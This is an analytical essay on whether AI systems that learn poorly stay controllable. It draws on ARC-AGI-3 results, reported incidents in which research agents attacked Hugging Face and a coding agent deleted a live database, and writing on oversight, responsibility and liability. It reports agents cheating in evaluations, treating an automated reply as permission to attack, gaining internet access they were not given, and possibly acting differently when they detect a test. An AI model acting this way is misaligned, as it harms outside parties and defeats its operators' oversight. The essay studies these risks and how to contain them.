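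The low-scoring models count against the controllability claim. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in about one run in ten. Such attempts should have been very rare if poor learning were enough to keep a system within its operator's directions. Because the Institute was watching and caught them, a defender can still argue that an operator can contain such models, but not that they do only what she directs.

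The September simulation fits the view that better learning adds risk, because the attack rate rises with the ARC-AGI-3 score across all three models. But the Institute counted only completed attacks, which require both an attempt and the ability to finish it. If Sol and Astra had each attempted an attack in 35% of runs, and Sol had finished 18% of its attempts and Astra 83%, the results would have been about the same as those reported. The Institute also found more unsanctioned attack activity overall from Astra, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if a stronger model is no more inclined to attack, it is more dangerous to an operator when it can complete attacks that a weaker model can't.

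OpenAI's test ranks the two models in the opposite order, so the table doesn't establish a general relationship between learning efficiency and disobedience. The Institute's cheating rates don't establish one either. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 14.1% (67 of 475 runs), although Sol is newer. With about that many runs per model, the difference between 11.4% and 12.6% could easily be due to chance.

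Astra's conduct in the simulation also shows why a single obedience score can be misleading. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An operator who answered "no" might have stopped some of those attacks. But Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack after the Institute reworded the instructions to limit the scope to a list of local systems.

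The type of task also matters, since an efficient learner may have little need to break the rules if it can do its job within them. In a separate ARC-AGI-3 set-up, Astra could run its own code in a sandbox, where it wrote planners, search programs and small software libraries for the games. ARC Prize saw no evidence that it tried to break out. Astra could win those games legitimately, whereas many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks.

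All of these results come from tests that a model may recognise as tests. The 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that this is making testing before release harder, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The Institute considers this problem the main limitation of its simulation. A model might behave better because it detects a test, or worse because it infers that no real developer will be harmed.

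### Do the scores still measure learning efficiency?

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier benchmarks did. The earlier benchmarks measured the percentage of puzzles a system solved, while ARC-AGI-3 also compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed. Each action in an unfamiliar game gives the player more experience of it, so a player that wins in fewer actions has learned from less experience.

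The errors of earlier models look like poor learning. ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could often tell what an action had changed but failed to turn this into a general rule. Sometimes they mistook a game for one from their training. Sometimes they completed a level without learning how the game worked, so their success didn't help them later.

Astra did much better. With OpenAI's features for preserving its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize's human testers were about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, but it now says Astra has passed human parity on this measure.

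It's less clear how much of this efficiency comes from the model itself. Astra's best score rose from 62.7% on the Standard harness to 99.9% on the one that preserved its reasoning. With its reasoning preserved, it scored 96.7% even at the setting with no reasoning effort. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two similar settings, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. ARC Prize prefers a standard harness for comparing models fairly, but an operator needs to know how well her agent learns in the software she runs it in, and a standard harness may underestimate that.

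Counting actions also leaves out whatever a model learned before the game began. Like the first ARC puzzles, the games require no schooling, and some are private. But training on enough similar games could lower a model's action count without making it a more efficient learner. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the world. A model that can work out a game in a few moves may not be able to work out what a security team will do next.

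Defenders of the controllability claim could cite these doubts to reject ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of learning efficiency, but they would then lose some of the best evidence that earlier models learned poorly. If they accept the measure, Astra no longer counts as a skilled system that learns poorly, so the claim gives no reason to think it is controllable.

### Weak in some ways and dangerous all the same

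A single score may also hide the ability that matters. At a summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Bengio spoke about "jagged" AI, which does many complex tasks extremely well and many simple ones very badly. Das reports in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* that Bengio sees little sense in waiting for a moment when AI reaches the human level if this unevenness continues. Systems could already have dangerous capabilities while being weak in other ways, so he called for careful scientific evaluation of what they can do.

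Sol scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can solve, but agents running on it took part in the Hugging Face attack. The attack drew on security skills that the games don't test, so Sol's low score didn't mean it was too limited to cause trouble.

Uneven skills can also help an operator. Suppose that getting past a safeguard takes five steps, and a system succeeds at four of them 99% of the time but at the fifth only 10% of the time. It gets through in fewer than one try in ten. This protection weakens with repeated tries, and after 30 independent ones the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 95%. The operator also has to know which step is the weak one and watch for the next model to improve at it.

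Bengio later told The Straits Times that researchers need to measure the goals and drives behind AI systems' behaviour as well as their capabilities. A benchmark of unfamiliar games doesn't measure those goals and drives, and how quickly a model learns doesn't determine whether it will follow its instructions.

### Separating efficiency from skill

Astra and Sol differ in knowledge, training and learning ability, so comparing them can't show which difference changed their behaviour. A better experiment would use one model and vary only how well it learns during a task. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that researchers could do this by running the model with and without the settings that preserve its reasoning. Its weights would stay the same, and so would its stored skill and its training in obedience.

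Researchers would first check that both versions perform equally well on familiar work. If preserving the reasoning improved performance there too, they would have to choose shorter tasks until the two versions matched. They would also have to repeat the operator's instructions at every step. Otherwise the version with less memory might break a rule because the rule was no longer in its memory, as happened when OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email.

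Both versions would then work in a closed simulation with a harmless limit, such as a ban on changing files in one folder. In half of the runs, the safeguard enforcing the ban would be a common type that was probably described in the model's training data, and in the other half it would be one that the researchers had invented and kept secret. Some tasks would be impossible without breaking the ban, because a model that can finish its work within the limit has less reason to test it.

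The researchers would record attempts and successes separately, along with the number of failed tries before each success. After a violation, a person would explain what was wrong. The researchers would then see whether the model repeated the violation and whether it applied the explanation to a different limit. The results could support several conclusions:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
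| Preserved reasoning increases success against invented safeguards much more than against familiar ones | Efficient learners are harder to contain |
| Preserved reasoning reduces violations after a correction, including violations of other limits | Efficient learners are easier to correct |
| The version without preserved reasoning almost never breaks a limit, while the other often does | Poor learning keeps a system under control |
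| The two versions behave alike, and both often get past familiar safeguards | Stored skill and training matter more than learning efficiency |

More than one of these could be true. A model that learns more efficiently might get past a new safeguard more easily and also stop more readily when someone explains its error. The operator's best policy would then depend on whether she expects to be there to explain it.

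Only about 40 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 6.3% and 29.2%, at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 6% from 9% would take about 1,200 runs of each. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with models from several developers, since a single model's training might make it obedient in one set-up and not in the other.

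Changing the harness affects only what a model learns while it works, not how efficiently it learned during training. To study learning efficiency during training, developers would have to train pairs of models to the same level of skill from very different amounts of data, which would be far more expensive. But when an operator blocks an agent in the middle of a task, her control depends on what the agent can learn before she stops it, and the cheaper harness experiment tests this.

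## What must people and institutions do for a tool to stay a tool?

The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's live database used an access key it had found. If that key had worked only on the test copy, the same agent, with the same learning efficiency, could not have deleted the live data. Control depends on both the system and the people around it, so nobody can tell whether a system is under control by examining the system alone.

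Safety engineers have long applied this principle. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies to AI a method that Nancy Leveson developed for safety-critical industries. The method models people and machines as one control structure, in which controllers give commands and receive feedback. Control can fail anywhere in that structure, for example when a command comes too late or no longer fits the situation. At PocketOS, it failed because people hadn't realised how much the key allowed.

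People have different kinds of control over an AI system depending on their role. A company that rents an agent can usually switch it off but can't retrain the model. The developer can retrain it but may not know what the company's copy is doing.

### Power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor centered their view of AI on the idea that it is a tool people can and should keep under control. They thought this would require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

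They think people who worry about superintelligence should focus on power instead of intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Similarly, a brilliant adviser with no access to a company's bank account has less power over its money than a dull clerk who can sign cheques.

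Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps: AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and that power leads to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping AI systems from gaining that power.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion sounds like Chollet's, but their reasoning is different. If Chollet's argument from planning worked, control would take no effort, because a system that couldn't adapt would remain a tool whatever its operator did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. They think people have to build control and devote resources to it, which people can fail to do.

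A capable system may acquire power nobody gave it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started without internet access and used their skills to get it. An operator therefore has to set limits strong enough to contain a system with such skills, and stronger limits cost more. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will have AI to help them, and that AI is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people who use it. But AI helps only if people use it, and OpenAI had left its monitors off.

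### Between trust and constant approval

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. One is to train a model to behave well and then leave safety decisions to it. The other is to have a person approve every action. They expect that a system requiring such approval would either have its actions approved without real scrutiny or lose out to a less safe competitor.

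They doubt that training is a reliable defence, because a model often lacks the context that makes an action harmful. A marketing department and a criminal who wants to steal passwords may ask for a persuasive email in the same words. A model with more information about its users can judge requests better, but it can also leak more private information. They conclude that the main defences must lie elsewhere, for instance in filters that catch fraudulent emails whoever wrote them.

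Between the extremes, they list many methods that engineers already use for other technologies. Each one gives somebody a job to do:

| Method | How it limits harm | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Reveals how well a system works before and during use | Test it under realistic conditions |
| Monitoring | Shows when behaviour departs from what people expect | Respond to the alerts |
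| Circuit breaker | Stops the system when it crosses a set threshold | Choose the threshold |
| Fail-safe | Puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state | Work out which state is safe |
| Least privilege | Gives a system only the access its task requires | Find out what the task requires, and update it |
| Reversible actions | Lets people undo mistakes | Keep the means of undoing them out of the system's reach |

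An audit that only repeats the developer's tests can pass a flawed tool. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly relied on doctors having spotted the infection first.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected businesses to pay for this work largely out of self-interest. They argued that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable, and that regulation could deal with the exceptions. Their best evidence came from driverless cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the market leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

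They also expected companies to discover dangerous behaviour early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything important to do. This is plausible if early trials can do little damage. A company that tests whether its agents can break into computers can't assume that, because the trial itself can harm outsiders.

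### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject after the summer's incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

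Narayanan and Kapoor's admission about precautions is the most damaging to their original argument. They had relied on companies' incentives to produce control, but a company with plenty of money and expertise failed to use methods it already had. They now say AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. They also want standards for how companies organise and govern themselves.

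Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between security specialists, who mostly see the incidents as negligence, and the many AI safety researchers who see them as evidence that alignment is failing. They agree with the specialists that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but deny that decades-old security practice is enough for agents that keep improving. They call for research into new methods of control, tools that make existing methods easy to use, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They believe extra money would achieve more if spent on control than on alignment.

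They think several of their earlier claims have held up, especially the claim that dangerous behaviour would appear gradually enough for society to react. The agents' misconduct became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely.

That is a fair reading of the incidents, but it depends partly on the agents' incompetence. If later agents hide their traces better, the early warnings will become less reliable. The argument shares this weakness with the controllability claim, which also relies on something AI can't yet do. Kapoor and Narayanan are only "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up, and only if people invest in it.

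They would spread that investment beyond the AI companies. Their Knight First Amendment Institute paper, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that governments can pay for resilience now or have to take harsher and less effective measures later, such as trying to stop advanced AI from spreading. Resilience consists of many defences in different places, so it doesn't depend on a single chokepoint as such a ban would. One of these defences was Hugging Face's own security staff, who cut off the agents before OpenAI had identified them.

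### Whose reasons does the system follow?

Limiting a system's power doesn't ensure that it does the right thing within those limits. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many people supported it without agreeing on what it meant.

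Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility to people who act through machines. In the original theory, a person is responsible for an action if it results from a process that responds to reasons and is her own. The adapted version has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation, so that it would act differently if they were different. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to trace back to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects.

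Suppose a housing association lets an agent handle repair requests overnight. It reads tenants' messages, decides how urgent they are and books contractors. It can spend up to £500 on each job. One night in January, a tenant writes that her boiler has stopped working and that she has a newborn.

The danger to the baby is a reason to send someone immediately. If the agent books an emergency visit in this case but an ordinary one for a dripping tap, it is tracking that reason. But suppose it has learned to treat a message as urgent only if it contains the word "emergency". The tenant didn't use that word, so the agent books a visit for the following week. It has failed the tracking condition, even though it hasn't broken any rule or exceeded its spending limit.

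The tracing condition depends on what people know. The developer's engineers understand how the agent can fail but know nothing about these tenants, while the housing manager knows the tenants but has learned about the agent only from a sales demonstration. Putting her name on the contract would not meet the condition. The association would have to teach her what the agent gets wrong, let her test it on old requests and give her the authority to suspend it.

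| | The manager understands the agent and answers for it | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent responds to the danger to the baby | Meaningful human control | A good result that nobody had grounds to count on |
| The agent responds only to the word "emergency" | The manager can foresee the failure and is to blame if she allows it | A bad result that nobody was in a position to foresee |

Neither condition requires a person to approve each booking. An employee who clicks "approve" 300 times a night without reading the messages does not help meet either one. The association could meet the tracking condition without a smarter agent by sending every winter message about heating to an employee on call. This would count because the system in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account includes the people and procedures around the machine.

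This account gives little support to the idea that poor learning makes a system controllable. A poor learner is more likely to miss a reason that appears in an unfamiliar form, such as a tenant's message that she can see her breath indoors. People can make up for this if they know in advance which reasons matter, but those are easier to identify for boiler repairs than for an open-ended task.

The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons are relevant. The association's finance director may want fewer emergency visits, and an agent that served her wishes perfectly could leave the baby in the cold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, but people disagree about those too.

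### When nobody seems to be responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem of missing responsibility in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold manufacturers or operators responsible for a machine's behavior because they can predict and influence it. Matthias argued that this fails for machines that learn in use, since their rules change after they leave the factory and their makers can't predict the results. He concluded that holding the makers responsible would then be unjust. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

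Matthias's responsibility gap can arise even with a model that learns nothing after its release. His argument depends on what people can predict, and developers often can't predict what a fixed model will do, even though it is the same model they tested.

Matthias probably overstated the gap. A person can be responsible for using a machine she knows is unpredictable, just as someone who lets a nervous dog off its lead is responsible without knowing whom it will bite. The housing manager makes a choice if she knows that the agent misjudges unusual messages and still leaves it in charge on a freezing night. It is harder to decide whether she is responsible if she had good reason to think the agent was reliable.

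An AI agent can't take the place of the person responsible for a plan. Archer and Suhendra argue that people take responsibility for a plan when they step back from it, question it and make it their own, and that a language model can't do this.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, argues in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) that AI has separated the ability to act successfully, which he calls agency, from the need to be intelligent. He agrees with Chollet that these systems are skilled without being intelligent, though he uses "intelligent" more broadly. But his phrase allows for an unintelligent system that can still act, a possibility the word "tool" tends to hide.

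Floridi has also explained how people make unintelligent machines useful by building a suitable environment around them, which he calls enveloping. A dishwasher works because people have built a closed box in which hot water and detergent are enough to clean plates, so the machine doesn't have to scrub them at a sink as a person would.

The housing association could do something similar by replacing free-text messages with a form with questions about heating, leaks and young children. The agent would miss fewer emergencies, but tenants would have to fit their problems into its boxes. An agent with access to the open internet has no such envelope unless its operator builds one.

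### Who pays for a "rogue" agent?

Companies and journalists often describe agents that break into other people's computers as "rogue". *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this language helps companies escape blame. Investigators who start by asking why a model behaved as it did may treat the harm as new and unforeseeable. Nguyen and colleagues want them to start by asking what managers decided and which safeguards failed.

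By one count, 64 days passed between the first warning at OpenAI and the end of the incident. OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July, two days after an alert revealed that an intruder had administrator access to an internal service. It confirmed on 20 July that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, but it didn't shut down the research models until 23 July, and it found one last version still running on 29 July. These dates strengthen the case against the company. They also show that even an operator who knows they must stop a system may need days to find and halt every copy.

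OpenAI wrote that its models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Nguyen and colleagues object to the word "misaligned" because it puts the fault in the model. But a company has to understand a model's behaviour to correct it. Doing so needn't excuse the managers, just as asking why a dog bites needn't excuse the owner who left the gate open.

Nguyen and colleagues add that there is no evidence these agents could not be controlled. That may be right, but the lack of evidence proves little because, as they also complain, nearly everything the public knows comes from a few documents, several of them from OpenAI.

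In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable says that models have no agency and merely optimise what people ask of them. He wants the law to hold developers and deployers strictly liable, so that a victim wouldn't have to show that anyone was careless. His argument could be right even though Tenable sells security products and would benefit if companies had to spend more on them.

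Victims have less certain legal options in the US. Cyprus Mail's *Who pays when autonomous AI agents hack corporate networks?* (2026) reports that civil claims would probably depend on negligence, a failure to take precautions against foreseeable harm. The federal law against unauthorised computer access requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program causes the intrusion. According to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that a criminal defendant would have to be at least reckless. But he expects foreseeability to be easier to prove in future cases, because such attacks have now happened.

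Negligence is hard to prove when there is no settled standard of reasonable care for training and containing an advanced model, and when the developer holds most of the evidence. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, raises both problems in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, an opinion piece for the newsletter Transformer. He would solve them with strict liability, which already applies to keepers of wild animals.

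A standard test of negligence shows what difference this would make. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if she omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Here P is the reduction in the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a company's agents have a 5% chance each year of causing someone else a $2 million loss. A safeguard that costs $30,000 a year would reduce that chance to 1%, preventing an expected loss of $80,000, so the company is negligent if it doesn't adopt it. A second safeguard would remove the remaining 1% chance, but it costs $50,000 a year and would prevent an expected loss of only $20,000, so the company can reasonably decline it.

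If the agents still cause the loss, the victim bears it under a negligence rule and the company pays for it under strict liability. The company has the same reason to buy the first safeguard and omit the second under either rule. But under strict liability it also has to count the remaining $20,000 a year as a cost of running the agents, and it may decide they aren't worth it.

People who call AI a tool can use the word to argue for strict liability, since a company should answer for what its tools do. The argument may be good, but it doesn't show that anyone controls the AI. Strict liability also covers tigers, which aren't tools. A keeper must pay for the injuries her tiger causes even if she locked the cage properly, because a tiger remains dangerous despite reasonable care. The rule settles who bears the loss, including when control has failed through nobody's fault.

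Weil also considers a law that would treat an AI system somewhat like an employee. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer is too rough at the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Similarly, a company would be liable for an agent that broke the law to complete its task, but probably not for one that pursued a goal it had picked up by accident in training. The company might escape liability in the cases where it had the least control over the agent.

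Liability can still give companies a reason to build controllable systems. It works less well if nobody sues, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue. It also can't make a company pay more than it has. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that a panel in Washington discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the US scheme for nuclear power.

### What European law requires

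Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice abnormal behaviour and guard against trusting it too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, a requirement that resembles the tracing condition.

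These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new start dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as lifts.

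Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. The housing association's repairs agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product's release, so Article 14 probably wouldn't have covered the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

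Where Article 14 does apply, providers must match oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A stop button would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent finished in nine seconds. Effective oversight of an agent that fast has to include deciding beforehand which keys it can find.
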